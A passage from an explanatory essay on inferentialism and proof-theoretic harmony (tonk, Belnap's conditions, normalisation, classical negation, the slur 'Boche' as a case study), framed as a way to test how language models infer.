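# Harmony between the grounds and consequences of a concept as a test of language models

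## What is an inferential role, and what does it mean for a language model to infer?

In the philosophy of language, inferentialism is the view that words get their meaning from the part they play in inference. The inferential role of a term consists of what justifies someone in applying it and what follows once they have. The twentieth-century philosophers Michael Dummett and Dag Prawitz held that these two parts must match, a requirement Dummett called harmony. The idea came from the study of logical words such as "and" and "if". Since it concerns only how a speaker moves from one sentence to another, researchers can also apply it to a language model, whose every step they can record.

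### Two accounts of meaning

On the more familiar account of meaning, "red" means what it does because it stands for a property, the colour red. "The scarf is red" is true if the scarf has that property, and the inference from "the scarf is scarlet" to "the scarf is red" is good because it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, a survey of the field, call this the referential approach and present inferentialism as its reversal. An inferentialist starts with inferences, such as those from "scarlet" to "red", from "red" to "coloured", and from "red" to "not green". On this view, the inferences fix the meaning of "red", and reference and truth are explained in terms of them. An inferentialist can still agree that "red" refers to red things.

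The American philosopher Robert Brandom argues in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* that inferentialism holds even for "red", a word people apply by looking rather than by inferring. He borrows an example from Wilfrid Sellars. A parrot that squawks "That's red" in front of red things may sort them as reliably as a person does. But the parrot does not treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", or as ruling out "That's green", so it responds to red things without having the concept. Inferences like the one from "That's scarlet" to "That's red" are called material inferences, and they are good because of what their non-logical words mean.

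Inferentialists disagree about which inferences belong to a term's inferential role. If every inference did, Murzi and Steinberger observe, nobody could understand "measurable cardinal", a term from set theory, without also seeing that if Puck is a cat, Puck is an animal. Inferentialists also disagree about whether a role consists of the inferences speakers are disposed to make or those they ought to make. This difference matters in practice for a language model because experiments can reveal its dispositions, but determining what it ought to infer requires a standard outside the model.

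### Natural deduction and Gentzen's remark

Inferentialism suits logical words best, because there is no obvious thing in the world that "and" stands for. The rules for these words have a standard form in natural deduction, a method of proof that Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski published independently in 1934. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) identifies the subproof as the method's distinctive device. In a subproof, the reasoner assumes something for the sake of argument and works out what follows. Each logical word has two kinds of rules. An introduction rule specifies the grounds for inferring a sentence containing the word, and an elimination rule specifies what one may infer from such a sentence.

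| Word | Introduction rule | Elimination rule |
|---|---|---|
| and | From A and from B, infer "A and B". | From "A and B", infer A. From "A and B", infer B. |
| if | Assume A and derive B. Then infer "if A, then B", which no longer depends on the assumption. | From "if A, then B" together with A, infer B. |

A short proof shows how the rules for "if" work. Suppose we know that if it rains, the streets flood, and that if the streets flood, the buses stop. We then assume that it rains. The elimination rule gives "the streets flood", and using it again gives "the buses stop". The introduction rule then lets us drop the assumption and conclude "if it rains, the buses stop", which holds whether or not it is raining.

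Gentzen also remarked that the introduction rules are, in a manner of speaking, "the 'definitions' of the symbols concerned", and that an elimination rule merely draws a consequence from such a definition. Inferentialists have been developing this idea ever since. For example, anyone who reached "A and B" by the introduction rule already had both A and B, so the elimination rules for "and" give them nothing new. Gentzen expected that, under certain requirements, each elimination rule would be a unique function of its introduction rule. He cannot have meant that one set of rules is literally deducible from the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics* notes. In 1965, Prawitz took "definition" and "consequence" as metaphors that needed a precise replacement. Naibo and Takahashi (2021), in *Harmony in the Light of Computational Ludics*, point out that Gentzen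 was probably speaking less metaphorically than it seemed, because an unpublished draft of his thesis, which Jan von Plato discovered in 2005, already contained technical results close to those Prawitz later obtained.

The rules for "and" are enough to recover the truth conditions that the referential account starts from, provided they never lead from truth to falsehood. The introduction rule then guarantees that "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true, and the elimination rules guarantee that each part is true if "A and B" is true. So "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are, which is the standard textbook definition. Not every pair of rules yields coherent truth conditions, as Arthur Prior showed in 1960 with "tonk", an invented connective whose rules let one prove anything.

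Dummett extended the two-part pattern beyond logic to sentences in general. He argued that the grounds for asserting a sentence should be in harmony with the consequences of asserting it. Prawitz turned Gentzen's remark into a definition of a valid argument. In *Meaning approached via proofs*, an argument that ends by applying an introduction rule is valid if its parts are valid, and any other argument is justified to the extent that one can convert it to that form. Brandom applies the pattern to ordinary concepts and holds that anyone who uses a concept endorses the inference from its grounds to its consequences.

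### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) so that the tokens that really came next receive higher probability. Multiplying token by token gives the probability of a whole sentence B, made up of tokens b₁ to bₙ, after a text A:

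P(B | A) = P(b₁ | A) × P(b₂ | A, b₁) × … × P(bₙ | A, b₁, …, bₙ₋₁)

The text that a user supplies is the prompt. To produce an answer, the program chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. It may always choose the most probable token, or it may sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. The model produces written reasoning, or chain of thought, in the same way. It writes intermediate steps before its answer, and every later token depends on those steps as well as on the prompt. Many developers now add further training that rewards long reasoning of this kind when it ends in correct answers.

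Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, restates a rule of logic in these terms. Take every pair of texts x and y such that the rule leads from x to y. The model respects the rule, to within a margin δ, if

P(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

for all those pairs, and if this continues to hold when someone rewords x without changing its logic. Højer is a sceptic. Training rewards a match with existing text and nothing in it enforces the condition, so Højer would stop calling what models do "reasoning" and call it "inference", in the statistician's sense of prediction. The argument is sound as far as guarantees go. It does not settle how consistent any particular model is, because a regularity learned from text can be as strict as a rule, and only measurement will show whether it is.

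### Three things "the model infers B from A" can mean

According to Prawitz (2024), in *The Validity of Inference and Argument*, a person who infers performs an act in which they hold the premises to support the conclusion. The word "therefore" marks the difference between this act and a mere sequence of sentences. It is not enough that the conclusion follows from the premises; if it were, Prawitz remarks, no proof would ever need more than one step. Nobody can observe a model holding one sentence to support another (whether a model can do so at all is discussed later), so researchers measure something else instead.

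Saying that a language model infers "The scarf is red" from "The scarf is scarlet" can mean three things, which can be called probability, stated judgement and use. In the probability sense, the model gives the second sentence a high probability after the first. A researcher can check this by supplying "The scarf is scarlet, so it is" and measuring the probability of "red". In the stated judgement sense, the model answers "yes" when a prompt asks whether the second sentence follows from the first. In the use sense, the model uses the second sentence once it has the first. For example, given that the scarf is scarlet and that red things go in the left-hand drawer, it puts the scarf in that drawer, though the prompt never called the scarf red. Use is the closest to what Prawitz describes, since in an argument the conclusion of one inference becomes a premise of the next.

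Probability is the easiest to measure but the hardest to interpret. Some sentences are likely after almost anything, so a high probability for B after A means little unless it is compared with the probability of B without A, or with that of a rival to B. Nor does a low probability show that the model rejects B. As *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) stresses, a model gives every string some probability, and that probability depends on both the string's message and its grammatical form. The paper's remedy is to compare two strings with nearly the same message.

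A language model's probabilities also reflect writers' habits. Merrill and colleagues argued in 2022 that an ideal model's probabilities should reveal which sentences entail which, assuming that people never say anything redundant. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) tried a similar test on real models. The test identified entailments well above chance across many datasets, but its scores ran in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted, probably because people often repeat what they have already implied, for instance when they explain something. So the probabilities carry information about what follows from what, but researchers can't simply treat "probable" as meaning "follows".

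A model's stated judgements can differ from its probabilities even when both are generally accurate. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences, and separately asked the model about them. Both methods were highly accurate, but their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means that they often went wrong on different sentences. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random start. The study tested grammar, so the figure may not carry over to inference, but the results do rule out treating a model's answers as a report of its probabilities.

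Whether it is better to measure a model's probabilities or to ask it for a judgement can depend on the model. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word carries the stress, as in "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book". In 92 of the pairs, the background entailed one sentence and not the other, and the model had to continue from "Therefore", so these items come close to a test of inference. Accuracy by probability was above chance for every model. Small models did worse when asked, but some larger ones did far better, and the highest score, 95.3%, came from a model choosing between the two sentences side by side. Pasternak attributes this to models rarely producing capitals or italics unless requested, which distorts the probabilities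 but has little effect on judgements about sentences already in the prompt. Consistent with this, accuracy by probability fell further than accuracy by choice when random symbols replaced the usual marks of emphasis. Pasternak suggests that the two methods may test different abilities, roughly production and comprehension.

Use can fail even when the other two succeed, because a model may arrive at B and then infer nothing from it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small models from scratch on invented facts of the form "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", together with some questions that required chaining two facts. The models learned all the single facts. They could chain new pairs if the second fact had already served as a second step in training, but stayed near chance if it had appeared only alone. The researchers found that the lower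 layers computed B correctly, but the upper layers had learned from single facts only to pass on a finished answer and could not get from B to C. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, report a related failure in a model that did learn to chain facts. Its accuracy on such questions declined with continued training on every token, although it could still recall both facts.

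In both studies the models had to answer at once. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness after training on ordinary text. Most models were close to guessing when asked for a birth year that they could work out only through a second person born in the same year. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%, and it lost most of that advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. These models are small by current standards, so the results are better evidence of how the gap arises than of how large it is in the most capable systems. Written reasoning also changes the task, because once the model has written B, it can read B when it takes the next step. A test of use therefore has to specify whether the model was allowed to write out its reasoning.

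A test of harmony compares a measurement of a term's grounds with a measurement of its consequences. If a researcher measured the grounds by asking the model and the consequences by probability, the two might fail to match for reasons unrelated to the term. Later sections therefore specify which of the three the researchers measured in each experiment.

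## What does harmony require of the rules for a logical word?

If rules fix the meaning of a logical word, it might seem that anyone could create a meaningful word by writing down an introduction rule and an elimination rule. Prior's tonk was a challenge to this idea. It appeared in a short 1960 paper called "The Runabout Inference-Ticket", and it takes one rule from "or" and one from "and". "Or" has two introduction rules: from A, infer "A or B", and from B, infer "A or B". Tonk copies the one that starts from A. Its elimination rule copies the step from "A and B" to B. Together they lead from any sentence to any other in two steps:

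1. Snow is white. (premise)
2. Snow is white tonk the Moon is made of cheese. (tonk introduction, from 1)
3. The Moon is made of cheese. (tonk elimination, from 2)

An inferentialist therefore needs a principled reason for rejecting tonk while keeping "and", "or" and "if".

### Belnap's two conditions

Nuel Belnap replied to Prior in 1962, in "Tonk, Plonk and Plink". He pointed out that we already accept some inferences and reject others before we add a word, and that its definition has to respect this. The new rules must be a conservative extension, which means that they make no new conclusion provable among sentences that do not contain the new word. Tonk fails because it lets us infer "the Moon is made of cheese" from "snow is white". Neither sentence contains "tonk", and the inference was not available before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic*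 describes conservative extension as Belnap's test for whether a connective with the given rules exists at all.

Belnap's other condition is uniqueness. To test it, we give a second word the same rules and check whether sentences with the two words follow from each other. "And" passes because, if "and*" has the same rules, we can infer A and B separately from "A and B", then use them to introduce "A and* B". The same steps work in reverse. A word fails the test if its only rule is "from B, infer 'A plonk B'". This rule is harmless, but it holds for both "or" and "if", since from B we can also infer "if A, then B". It therefore doesn't settle which of the two "plonk" means, if either.

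Both conditions depend on the inferences we accepted beforehand. Romero Rodríguez, a philosopher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, notes that tonk makes everything provable only if consequence is transitive, meaning that whatever follows from a consequence of A also follows from A. Someone who refused to chain inferences could accept both of tonk's rules and still reject the step from snow to cheese. Few people would give up chaining inferences. But whether a word extends a language conservatively can also depend on which other words the language contains, so philosophers looked for a condition on the word's own rules.

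### Removing detours

Prawitz stated such a condition in 1965 and called it the inversion principle, a name he took from Paul Lorenzen. Suppose a proof reaches a sentence by its introduction rule and then immediately applies the elimination rule to it. According to the principle, whatever justified the introduction already contains a proof of the final conclusion, so the two steps form a detour that we can cut out. In a phrase of Prawitz's that Naibo and Takahashi quote, the elimination simply "restores what had already been established". Logicians call the operation that removes a detour a local reduction. Here is a detour through "and":

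1. A (already proved)
2. B (already proved)
3. A and B (introduction, from 1 and 2)
4. A (elimination, from 3)

Line 4 repeats line 1, so the reduced proof stops at line 1. A detour through "if" is longer:

1. Assume A.
2. B (by some reasoning from 1)
3. If A, then B (introduction, dropping the assumption)
4. A (proved separately)
5. B (elimination, from 3 and 4)

To reduce it, we replace the assumption of A on line 1 with the separate proof of A, then follow the same reasoning to B. If that reasoning used the assumption several times, we have to copy in the proof of A each time, so a proof without detours can be much longer than the original.

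The elimination rule for "or" is proof by cases. From "A or B", together with a derivation of C from A and a derivation of C from B, it lets us infer C. A detour looks like this:

1. A (already proved)
2. A or B (introduction, from 1)
3. C follows from A (by some reasoning)
4. C follows from B (by some reasoning)
5. C (elimination, from 2, 3 and 4)

Since we already have A, we can apply the reasoning of line 3 to it directly and reach C, so we don't need the reasoning from B. If the proof had introduced "A or B" from B, we would use line 4 instead.

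Tonk has no reduction. Its rules let us go from A to "A tonk B" and then to B. To remove this detour, we would have to build a proof of B from the proof of A, which in general we can't do.

### Normal proofs and the detour that never ends

Prawitz also proved that if we keep removing detours from any proof in intuitionistic logic, we eventually reach a proof with none, called a normal proof. Intuitionistic logic consists of Gentzen's introduction and elimination rules, without any special rule for classical negation. Unlike the classical logic of most textbooks, it does not accept "A or not A" for every A. Logicians call Prawitz's theorem normalisation, and two useful facts follow from it.

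Every proof that rests on no assumptions can be rearranged to end with an introduction rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dummett turned this result into a philosophical thesis, the "fundamental assumption", that anyone entitled to assert a complex sentence could have reached it by its introduction rule. *On Dummett's Pragmatist Justification Procedure* (Oliveira, 2017) explains that every sentence in a normal proof is part of the proof's assumptions or of its conclusion. So if neither the assumptions nor the conclusion contain "and", a normal proof never uses the rules for "and", and adding the word could not have made anything new provable. A condition on a word's own rules therefore ensures that the whole language meets Belnap's condition.

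Normalisation requires more than a reduction for each detour, however, because the process of removing them might never finish. Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves provides an example. We can strip it down to a single sentence R, with the introduction rule "from 'not R', infer R" and the elimination rule "from R, infer 'not R'". If we introduce R and at once eliminate it, we are back at "not R", where we started, so this detour is removable. But the rules prove a contradiction:

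1. Assume R.
2. Not R (elimination, from 1)
3. Contradiction (from 1 and 2)
4. Not R (from 1 to 3, dropping the assumption)
5. R (introduction, from 4)
6. Contradiction (from 4 and 5)

Line 4 introduces "not R" and line 6 eliminates it. To remove this detour, we replace the assumption at line 1 with the proof of R that ends at line 5. Now the proof introduces R and immediately eliminates it, and when we remove that detour we get the original proof back. Prawitz noticed this loop in 1965, and Neil Tennant later found it in a wide range of paradoxes. Some logicians conclude that a proof without a normal form is not a genuine proof. On that view, we can keep the rules for R, and the mistake is accepting what they appear to prove.

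### Rules that are too weak

The inversion principle stops elimination rules from being too strong, but it does not stop them from being too weak. Suppose we kept the introduction rule for "and" and threw away the rule that leads from "A and B" to B. Every remaining detour would still reduce, though nobody could ever get B back out. Naibo and Takahashi describe a converse principle, recovery, which requires that the elimination rules give back everything needed to introduce the sentence again. The corresponding operation on proofs is local expansion. For "and" it works as follows:

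1. A and B (proved somehow)
2. A (elimination, from 1)
3. B (elimination, from 1)
4. A and B (introduction, from 2 and 3)

Without the discarded rule, line 3 would be missing and the expansion would fail. For "or", elimination comes last instead. We start from "A or B", infer "A or B" from A in one case and from B in the other, and then conclude "A or B" by cases.

Dummett called the two-way match stability. Quantum disjunction is a good test for it. This is a version of "or", written here as "or*", modelled on the logic that some philosophers have proposed for quantum mechanics. It has the same introduction rules as "or", but its elimination rule allows proof by cases from "A or* B" only if the first case uses no premise except A and the second uses none except B. Suppose we know that it is Monday and that the train is late or cancelled. With ordinary "or", we can use "it is Monday" in each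 case and conclude that either it is Monday and the train is late, or it is Monday and the train is cancelled. With "or*" we can't, because "it is Monday" is an extra premise.

The restriction blocks conclusions that the introduction rules justify. If we introduced "A or* B" from A, we can already derive anything that follows from A, with or without other premises. The simple expansion test does not detect this weakness, because in the expansion for "or" the case of A uses only A and the case of B uses only B, so the restriction blocks nothing. Jacinto and Read (2017), in *General-Elimination Stability*, raise a general doubt of this kind about local completeness, Frank Pfenning and Rowan Davies's name for the condition that the elimination rules are strong enough to recover the original sentence. Jacinto and Read then develop a broader version of the condition that they think captures what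 Dummett meant.

A weak rule can also cause trouble later, when someone adds a perfectly good word. Suppose a language has "and" and "or*", and we introduce ordinary "or":

1. A (premise)
2. B or* C (premise)
3. B or C (from 2, since "B or C" follows from B alone and from C alone)
4. (A and B) or* (A and C) (from 1 and 3, by ordinary proof by cases)

Neither the premises nor the conclusion contains ordinary "or", but we could not have reached line 4 without it. So adding ordinary "or" does not conservatively extend this language, although nothing is wrong with its own rules. The fault lies in the restricted rule that the language already had. Belnap's test shows that something is wrong, but not which word's rules are at fault.

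### Do removable detours guarantee a conservative extension?

In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991), Dummett treated removable detours ("intrinsic harmony"), conservative extension ("total harmony") and stability as separate demands. He had also used the idea of conservative extension to criticise a pejorative word. He conjectured that removable detours guarantee a conservative extension as long as the rest of the language is stable. This is a natural thought because a word should not let us prove anything new if we can infer from a statement containing it only what we needed to establish that statement.

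Kürbis (2026), in *Tableaux Rules for Theories of Definite Descriptions in Positive Free Logic*, considers rules for "the", as in "the author of *Waverley*". The rules normalise, and Kürbis finds them "as harmonious as any", yet they imply that at most one thing exists. In the background logic, a term may fail to pick out anything that exists, but "t = t" holds for every term t. The rules in effect make "the F is t" hold exactly when, for every existing thing y, y is F if and only if y is t. Let F be "identical to itself", and let t be "the thing identical to itself". Then "t = t" has the form "the F is t", so by the elimination rule every existing thing is identical to itself if and only if it is t. Since everything is identical to itself, every existing thing is t, and so at most one thing exists.

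This conclusion does not contain the word "the", so the addition is not conservative. Kürbis still favours the view that harmony should imply conservative extension, and leaves open whether the problem comes from the background logic, the word "the", or the decision to treat "the F" as a name. In 1994 Prawitz had offered a different counterexample, a truth predicate added to arithmetic. Kürbis suggests that the numbers, rather than the rules for "true", may cause the failure there. The case of "the" is harder to dismiss this way because it involves only quantifiers and identity.

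### Computing the elimination rule

Another approach to harmony starts from Gentzen's expectation that each elimination rule would be a function of the introduction rules. Read (2010), in *General-Elimination Harmony and the Meaning of the Logical Constants*, uses a general form of elimination rule for this purpose, modelled on proof by cases. Suppose a sentence S has n introduction rules, with premises Δ₁, …, Δₙ. The elimination rule is then:

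from S, together with a derivation of C from Δ₁, …, and a derivation of C from Δₙ, infer C.

If C follows from each possible ground for S, then C follows from S. For "or", this gives the familiar rule. "And" has one introduction rule, with A and B as premises, so the computed rule lets us infer C from "A and B" if C follows from A and B together. Taking C to be A, and then B, gives the usual pair of rules. A sentence with no introduction rules, which logicians use to express absurdity, has no cases to check, so anything follows from it. Some proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, generate elimination rules in a similar way.

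The procedure also shows what is wrong with tonk. Tonk's introduction rule is "from A, infer 'A tonk B'", so the procedure gives the elimination rule "from 'A tonk B' and a derivation of C from A, infer C". The strongest conclusion this rule allows is A, so a harmonious 'A tonk B' would be equivalent to A. Prior's elimination rule, which infers B from 'A tonk B', is therefore the wrong one.

Francez and Dyckhoff (2012), in *A Note on Harmony*, classified introduction rules, showed how to compute elimination rules from them, and proved that the computed rules always allow both local reduction and local expansion. This is a good reason to regard the computed rule as the right one, but the resulting system can still be inconsistent. The sentence R has the introduction rule "from 'not R', infer R", and its computed elimination rule is equivalent to "from R, infer 'not R'", which is the rule that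 produced the contradiction. Read accepts this outcome. On Read's view, harmony ensures that a word's introduction rules display its whole meaning, but that meaning may be inconsistent, so harmony is not the same as consistency, normalisation or conservative extension. In *Harmonic Inferentialism and the Logic of Identity* (2016), Read even proposed general-elimination harmony as the mark of a logical expression.

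Schroeder-Heister (2015), in *Harmony in Proof-Theoretic Semantics*, compares the introduction and elimination rules more directly, by translating each set into a formula and checking whether the two formulas are equivalent. For tonk, the introduction rule translates as A and the elimination rule as B, which are not equivalent.

### Why classical negation is a problem

In intuitionistic logic, "not A" means that A leads to a contradiction. We introduce it by assuming A and deriving a contradiction, and we eliminate it by combining it with A to get a contradiction. These rules are a special case of the rules for "if", and they are harmonious. Classical logic also lets us assume "not A", derive a contradiction and infer A, or equivalently go from "not not A" to A. This rule has no matching introduction. We introduce "not not A" by deriving a contradiction from "not A", and that derivation need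 not contain a proof of A.

The rule also fails Belnap's test if the background is intuitionistic. The standard example is Peirce's law, which contains no negation:

if (if (if A, then B), then A), then A.

We can prove it with classical negation as follows:

1. Assume: if (if A, then B), then A.
2. Assume: not A.
3. Assume: A.
4. B (since 2 and 3 contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction)
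5. If A, then B (from 3 and 4, dropping assumption 3)
6. A (from 1 and 5)
7. Contradiction (from 2 and 6)
8. A (by the classical rule, dropping assumption 2)
9. Peirce's law (from 1 to 8, dropping assumption 1)

We cannot prove it from the rules for "if" alone. To use line 1, we would first need to prove "if A, then B" by getting from A to B, and the rules for "if" give us no way to do that. So adding classical negation makes a new sentence about "if" provable.

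Results like these led several philosophers to reject classical logic. *Classical Harmony* (Milne 1994) reports that the harmony constraints of Dummett, Prawitz, Tennant and others had produced logics no stronger than intuitionistic logic, and that these philosophers held that classical logic has no justification of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the classical rule destroys the pattern on which Dummett's fundamental assumption depends. Classical logic proves "A or not A" for every A, but for some A it proves neither A nor "not A", so the introduction rules for "or" cannot justify the sentence in those cases. One response is to stop treating "or" as a basic word and read "A or B" as "not both not A and not B". Some harmony principles then hold for classical logic, though it no longer has a genuine "or".

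Defenders of classical logic often reply that the fault lies in the format of the proofs. Suppose that an argument may have several conclusions, with the understanding that at least one of them holds. Then Peirce's law needs no negation:

1. From A, conclude A, B. (At least one holds, since A does.)
2. With no assumptions, conclude "if A, then B", A. (The introduction rule for "if" drops the assumption A.)
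3. Assume: if (if A, then B), then A.
4. Conclude A. (In line 2, either A holds already or "if A, then B" holds, and then line 3 gives A.)

In multiple-conclusion systems, the rules for "if" already prove Peirce's law, so classical negation adds nothing to them. Francez (2014), in *Harmony in Multiple-Conclusion Natural-Deduction*, extended harmony and stability to these systems and formulated the reductions and expansions for classical logic. The main objection is that people argue for one conclusion at a time. It is also hard to explain what a list of alternative conclusions means without already using "or".

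Bilateralism, a term coined by Ian Rumfitt, keeps single conclusions but gives each sentence two sets of conditions, one for asserting it and one for denying it. Denying A justifies asserting "not A", and asserting A justifies denying "not A". Both rules also work in reverse. Double negation then becomes harmless, because asserting "not not A" justifies denying "not A", which justifies asserting A. But to get all of classical logic, a bilateralist also needs a principle connecting assertion and denial, that we may assert A if denying it leads to a contradiction. This principle plays the same role as the old classical rule. Bilateralists can answer that it governs assertion and denial in general and is not part of the meaning of "not". Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one thinks denial is as basic as assertion.

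### Prawitz's conjecture

The harmony conditions so far compare particular rules. Prawitz also asked which inferences the introduction rules justify altogether, if those rules define the logical words. On his definition, an argument without assumptions is valid if one can convert it to a valid argument that ends with an introduction rule. An argument with assumptions is valid if replacing its assumptions with valid arguments for them always produces a valid argument. Sentences without logical words need rules of their own, such as "from p, infer q". The definition is therefore relative to a set of these atomic rules, and an inference is logically valid if it is valid for every such set.

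Prawitz conjectured in 1973 that the valid inferences are exactly those of intuitionistic logic. As late as 2014 it seemed obvious to him that no elimination rules stronger than Gentzen's are justifiable from the introduction rules, and Dummett had found it "exceedingly plausible" that intuitionistic logic was the right one. But Thomas Piecha and Peter Schroeder-Heister showed in 2019 that the usual versions of the definition validate more. The extra inference is Harrop's rule:

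from "if not A, then B or C", infer "(if not A, then B) or (if not A, then C)".

For instance, from "if it doesn't rain, we'll walk or cycle", the rule would lead to "either we'll walk if it doesn't rain, or we'll cycle if it doesn't rain". Intuitionistic logic does not derive this, because the premise may hold without settling which. To see why Prawitz's definition allows it, consider a simpler case, worked through in Stafford (2023), in *Prawitz's Conjecture is False; So What?*, with an atomic sentence p in place of "not A":

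1. Suppose "if p, then q or r" is valid for a set S of atomic rules.
2. Add p to S as an axiom. Now "q or r" is valid.
3. A valid argument for "q or r" must be transformable into one that ends with an introduction rule, so q is valid or r is valid.
4. If q is valid once we have added p, then "if p, then q" was valid for S. If r is valid, then "if p, then r" was valid for S.
5. Either way, "(if p, then q) or (if p, then r)" is valid for S.

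Stafford argues that the trouble comes from step 2, not from the rules for "or" and "if". The definition makes a substantial assumption about atomic sentences, that we can always add p without adding anything that settles q or r. In a small example of Stafford's, every set of atomic rules that proves p also contains either "from p, infer q" or "from p, infer r". The inference from p to "q or r" is then valid, although neither "if p, then q" nor "if p, then r" is. Ordinary words can be related this way too. "Sandy is Mary's sibling" implies "Sandy is Mary's brother or Sandy is Mary's sister" without implying either one alone.

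Stafford's remedy is to require that an inference be valid for every choice of which sets of atomic rules to consider. With this change, the valid formulas are exactly those of intuitionistic propositional logic, so a revised conjecture is true. He compares this with ordinary semantics, where every model makes either p or "not p" true, but neither is a logical truth, because a logical truth must hold in all models. The comparison is fair, and it explains why Harrop's rule never looked like a consequence of what "or" means. But the remedy also limits the original project, because introduction rules for the logical words determine the logic only once we have adopted a suitably neutral view of all the other words.

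Gheorghiu and Pym (2022) say in *From Proof-Theoretic Validity to Base-Extension Semantics for Intuitionistic Propositional Logic* that the original conjecture is still open, because the known counterexamples apply to a slightly simplified definition. The disagreement is about which transformations of arguments to allow. Prawitz required a computable procedure. Stafford drops all mention of transformations and holds that this makes no difference if we understand transformations broadly enough.

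Definitions of validity that start from elimination rules have fared better. On this approach, an argument is valid if everything we could infer from its conclusion could already be inferred from its assumptions. Oliveira proved that intuitionistic propositional logic is complete for a version of Dummett's definition of this type, and Gheorghiu and Pym reached a similar result under certain conditions on the transformations and the atomic rules. If introduction and elimination rules were perfectly interchangeable, we would expect both starting points to yield the same logic without special adjustments. The main difference is in the rules for "or". Its introduction rules, read as the only ways to prove it, imply that a proof of "q or r" always shows which one holds, while its elimination rule only lets us infer what follows from each of them.

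### Where the definitions disagree

"And", "or" and "if" pass under all the definitions, and tonk fails under all of them. The results for the other cases depend on the definition, as the table shows. Here "stable" means that the elimination rules allow exactly the inferences that the introduction rules justify.

| Word or sentence | Does each detour reduce? | Conservative extension? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
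| tonk | no | no | no |
| quantum "or", added to "and" | yes | yes | no |
| R, with rules to and from "not R" | yes | no | yes |
| "the", with Kürbis's balanced rules | yes | no | apparently |
| classical negation, one conclusion | no | no | no |
| classical negation, several conclusions | yes | yes | yes |

Conservative extension is the best protection against absurd results, and it is the condition that rules out R and the troublesome rules for "the". But it allows quantum "or", whose rules are too weak, and whether classical negation passes depends on the format of the proofs. Reduction and expansion locate a fault in a particular word's rules, but they also allow some words that break the system.

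Definitions of harmony differ even about "and". Instead of the usual elimination rules, we could use "from 'A and B', infer A" together with "from 'A and B' and A, infer B". The same conclusions are provable either way, so under most definitions the choice doesn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter approach that also compares the proofs. On that approach, the alternative rules belong to "A and (if A, then B)", which is equivalent to "A and B" but a different sentence. Schroeder-Heister's *Open Problems in Proof-Theoretic Semantics* still lists finding a satisfactory notion of harmony as one of the field's three main open problems, along with extending these methods beyond logic.

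## Can harmony be demanded of ordinary concepts as well as logical words?

No logician lays down introduction and elimination rules for "cat" or "temperature". These words still have grounds and consequences, and Dummett thought the two could fail to match here as well. His example, in *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973), was "Boche", an old insult for Germans. The ground for applying it is that a person is German. The consequences are that the person is "barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans". McCullagh (2011), in *How to Use a Concept You Reject*, gives the two rules that the philosopher Paul Boghossian drew from this description:

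- from "x is German", infer "x is Boche"
- from "x is Boche", infer "x is cruel"

### "Boche" and "tonk"

We can apply these rules to Gotthold Lessing, an eighteenth-century German playwright who argued for religious tolerance:

1. Lessing was German. (premise)
2. Lessing was a Boche. (from 1)
3. Lessing was cruel. (from 2)

The argument has the same form as Prior's argument with tonk. Neither line 1 nor line 3 contains "Boche", so if we did not already accept the step from line 1 to line 3, adding the word is not a conservative extension of our language. We also cannot remove the detour through "Boche", because evidence that someone is German includes no evidence that they are cruel.

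"Boche" does far less damage than tonk, which lets us infer anything from anything. A more important difference for harmony is that "Boche" may or may not add a new inference, depending on what the speaker already believes. A xenophobe who thinks all Germans are cruel can get from line 1 to line 3 without the word, so for that speaker the extension is conservative. The word would therefore pass Belnap's test for the people who use it.

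Brandom took up the example in *Making It Explicit* to show how beliefs can give someone a reason to reject a concept. Suppose we don't accept that Germans are cruel. We can't say that there are no Boche, because that would amount to saying that there are no Germans. Nor can we say that there are Boche but they aren't cruel, because calling people Boche already commits us to their being cruel, so we can only refuse to use the word.

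### New inferences in science

In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom argues that conservative extension is the wrong thing to demand of ordinary concepts. His example is temperature. Suppose people measure temperature only with mercury thermometers, and know that water at sea level boils at 100 °C. Physicists then discover that the electrical resistance of a platinum wire rises steadily with temperature, and begin to use resistance as a second way of measuring it. They can now reason as follows:

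1. The wire in the pan has a certain resistance. (premise)
2. The water in the pan is at 100 °C. (from 1, by the new way of measuring)
3. The water is boiling. (from 2)

Lines 1 and 3 do not mention temperature, and nobody could have inferred one from the other before the revision. The revised concept is therefore not conservative, but this is not a flaw, because much of the value of a scientific concept lies in connecting observations that no one had connected.

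Brandom therefore asks whether we ought to endorse the inference from a concept's grounds to its consequences. Experiments support the step from resistance to boiling, but nothing supports the step from being German to being cruel. We could tell that tonk was defective from its rules alone, but to judge these concepts we also need to know facts about physics or Germans. McCullagh notes that Boghossian wanted a criterion for defective concepts that we could apply without investigating the world, while Brandom accepts that the answer may depend on our empirical beliefs. The comparison with temperature favours Brandom, since the two arguments have the same form and differ only in whether the facts support them.

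### Williamson's account

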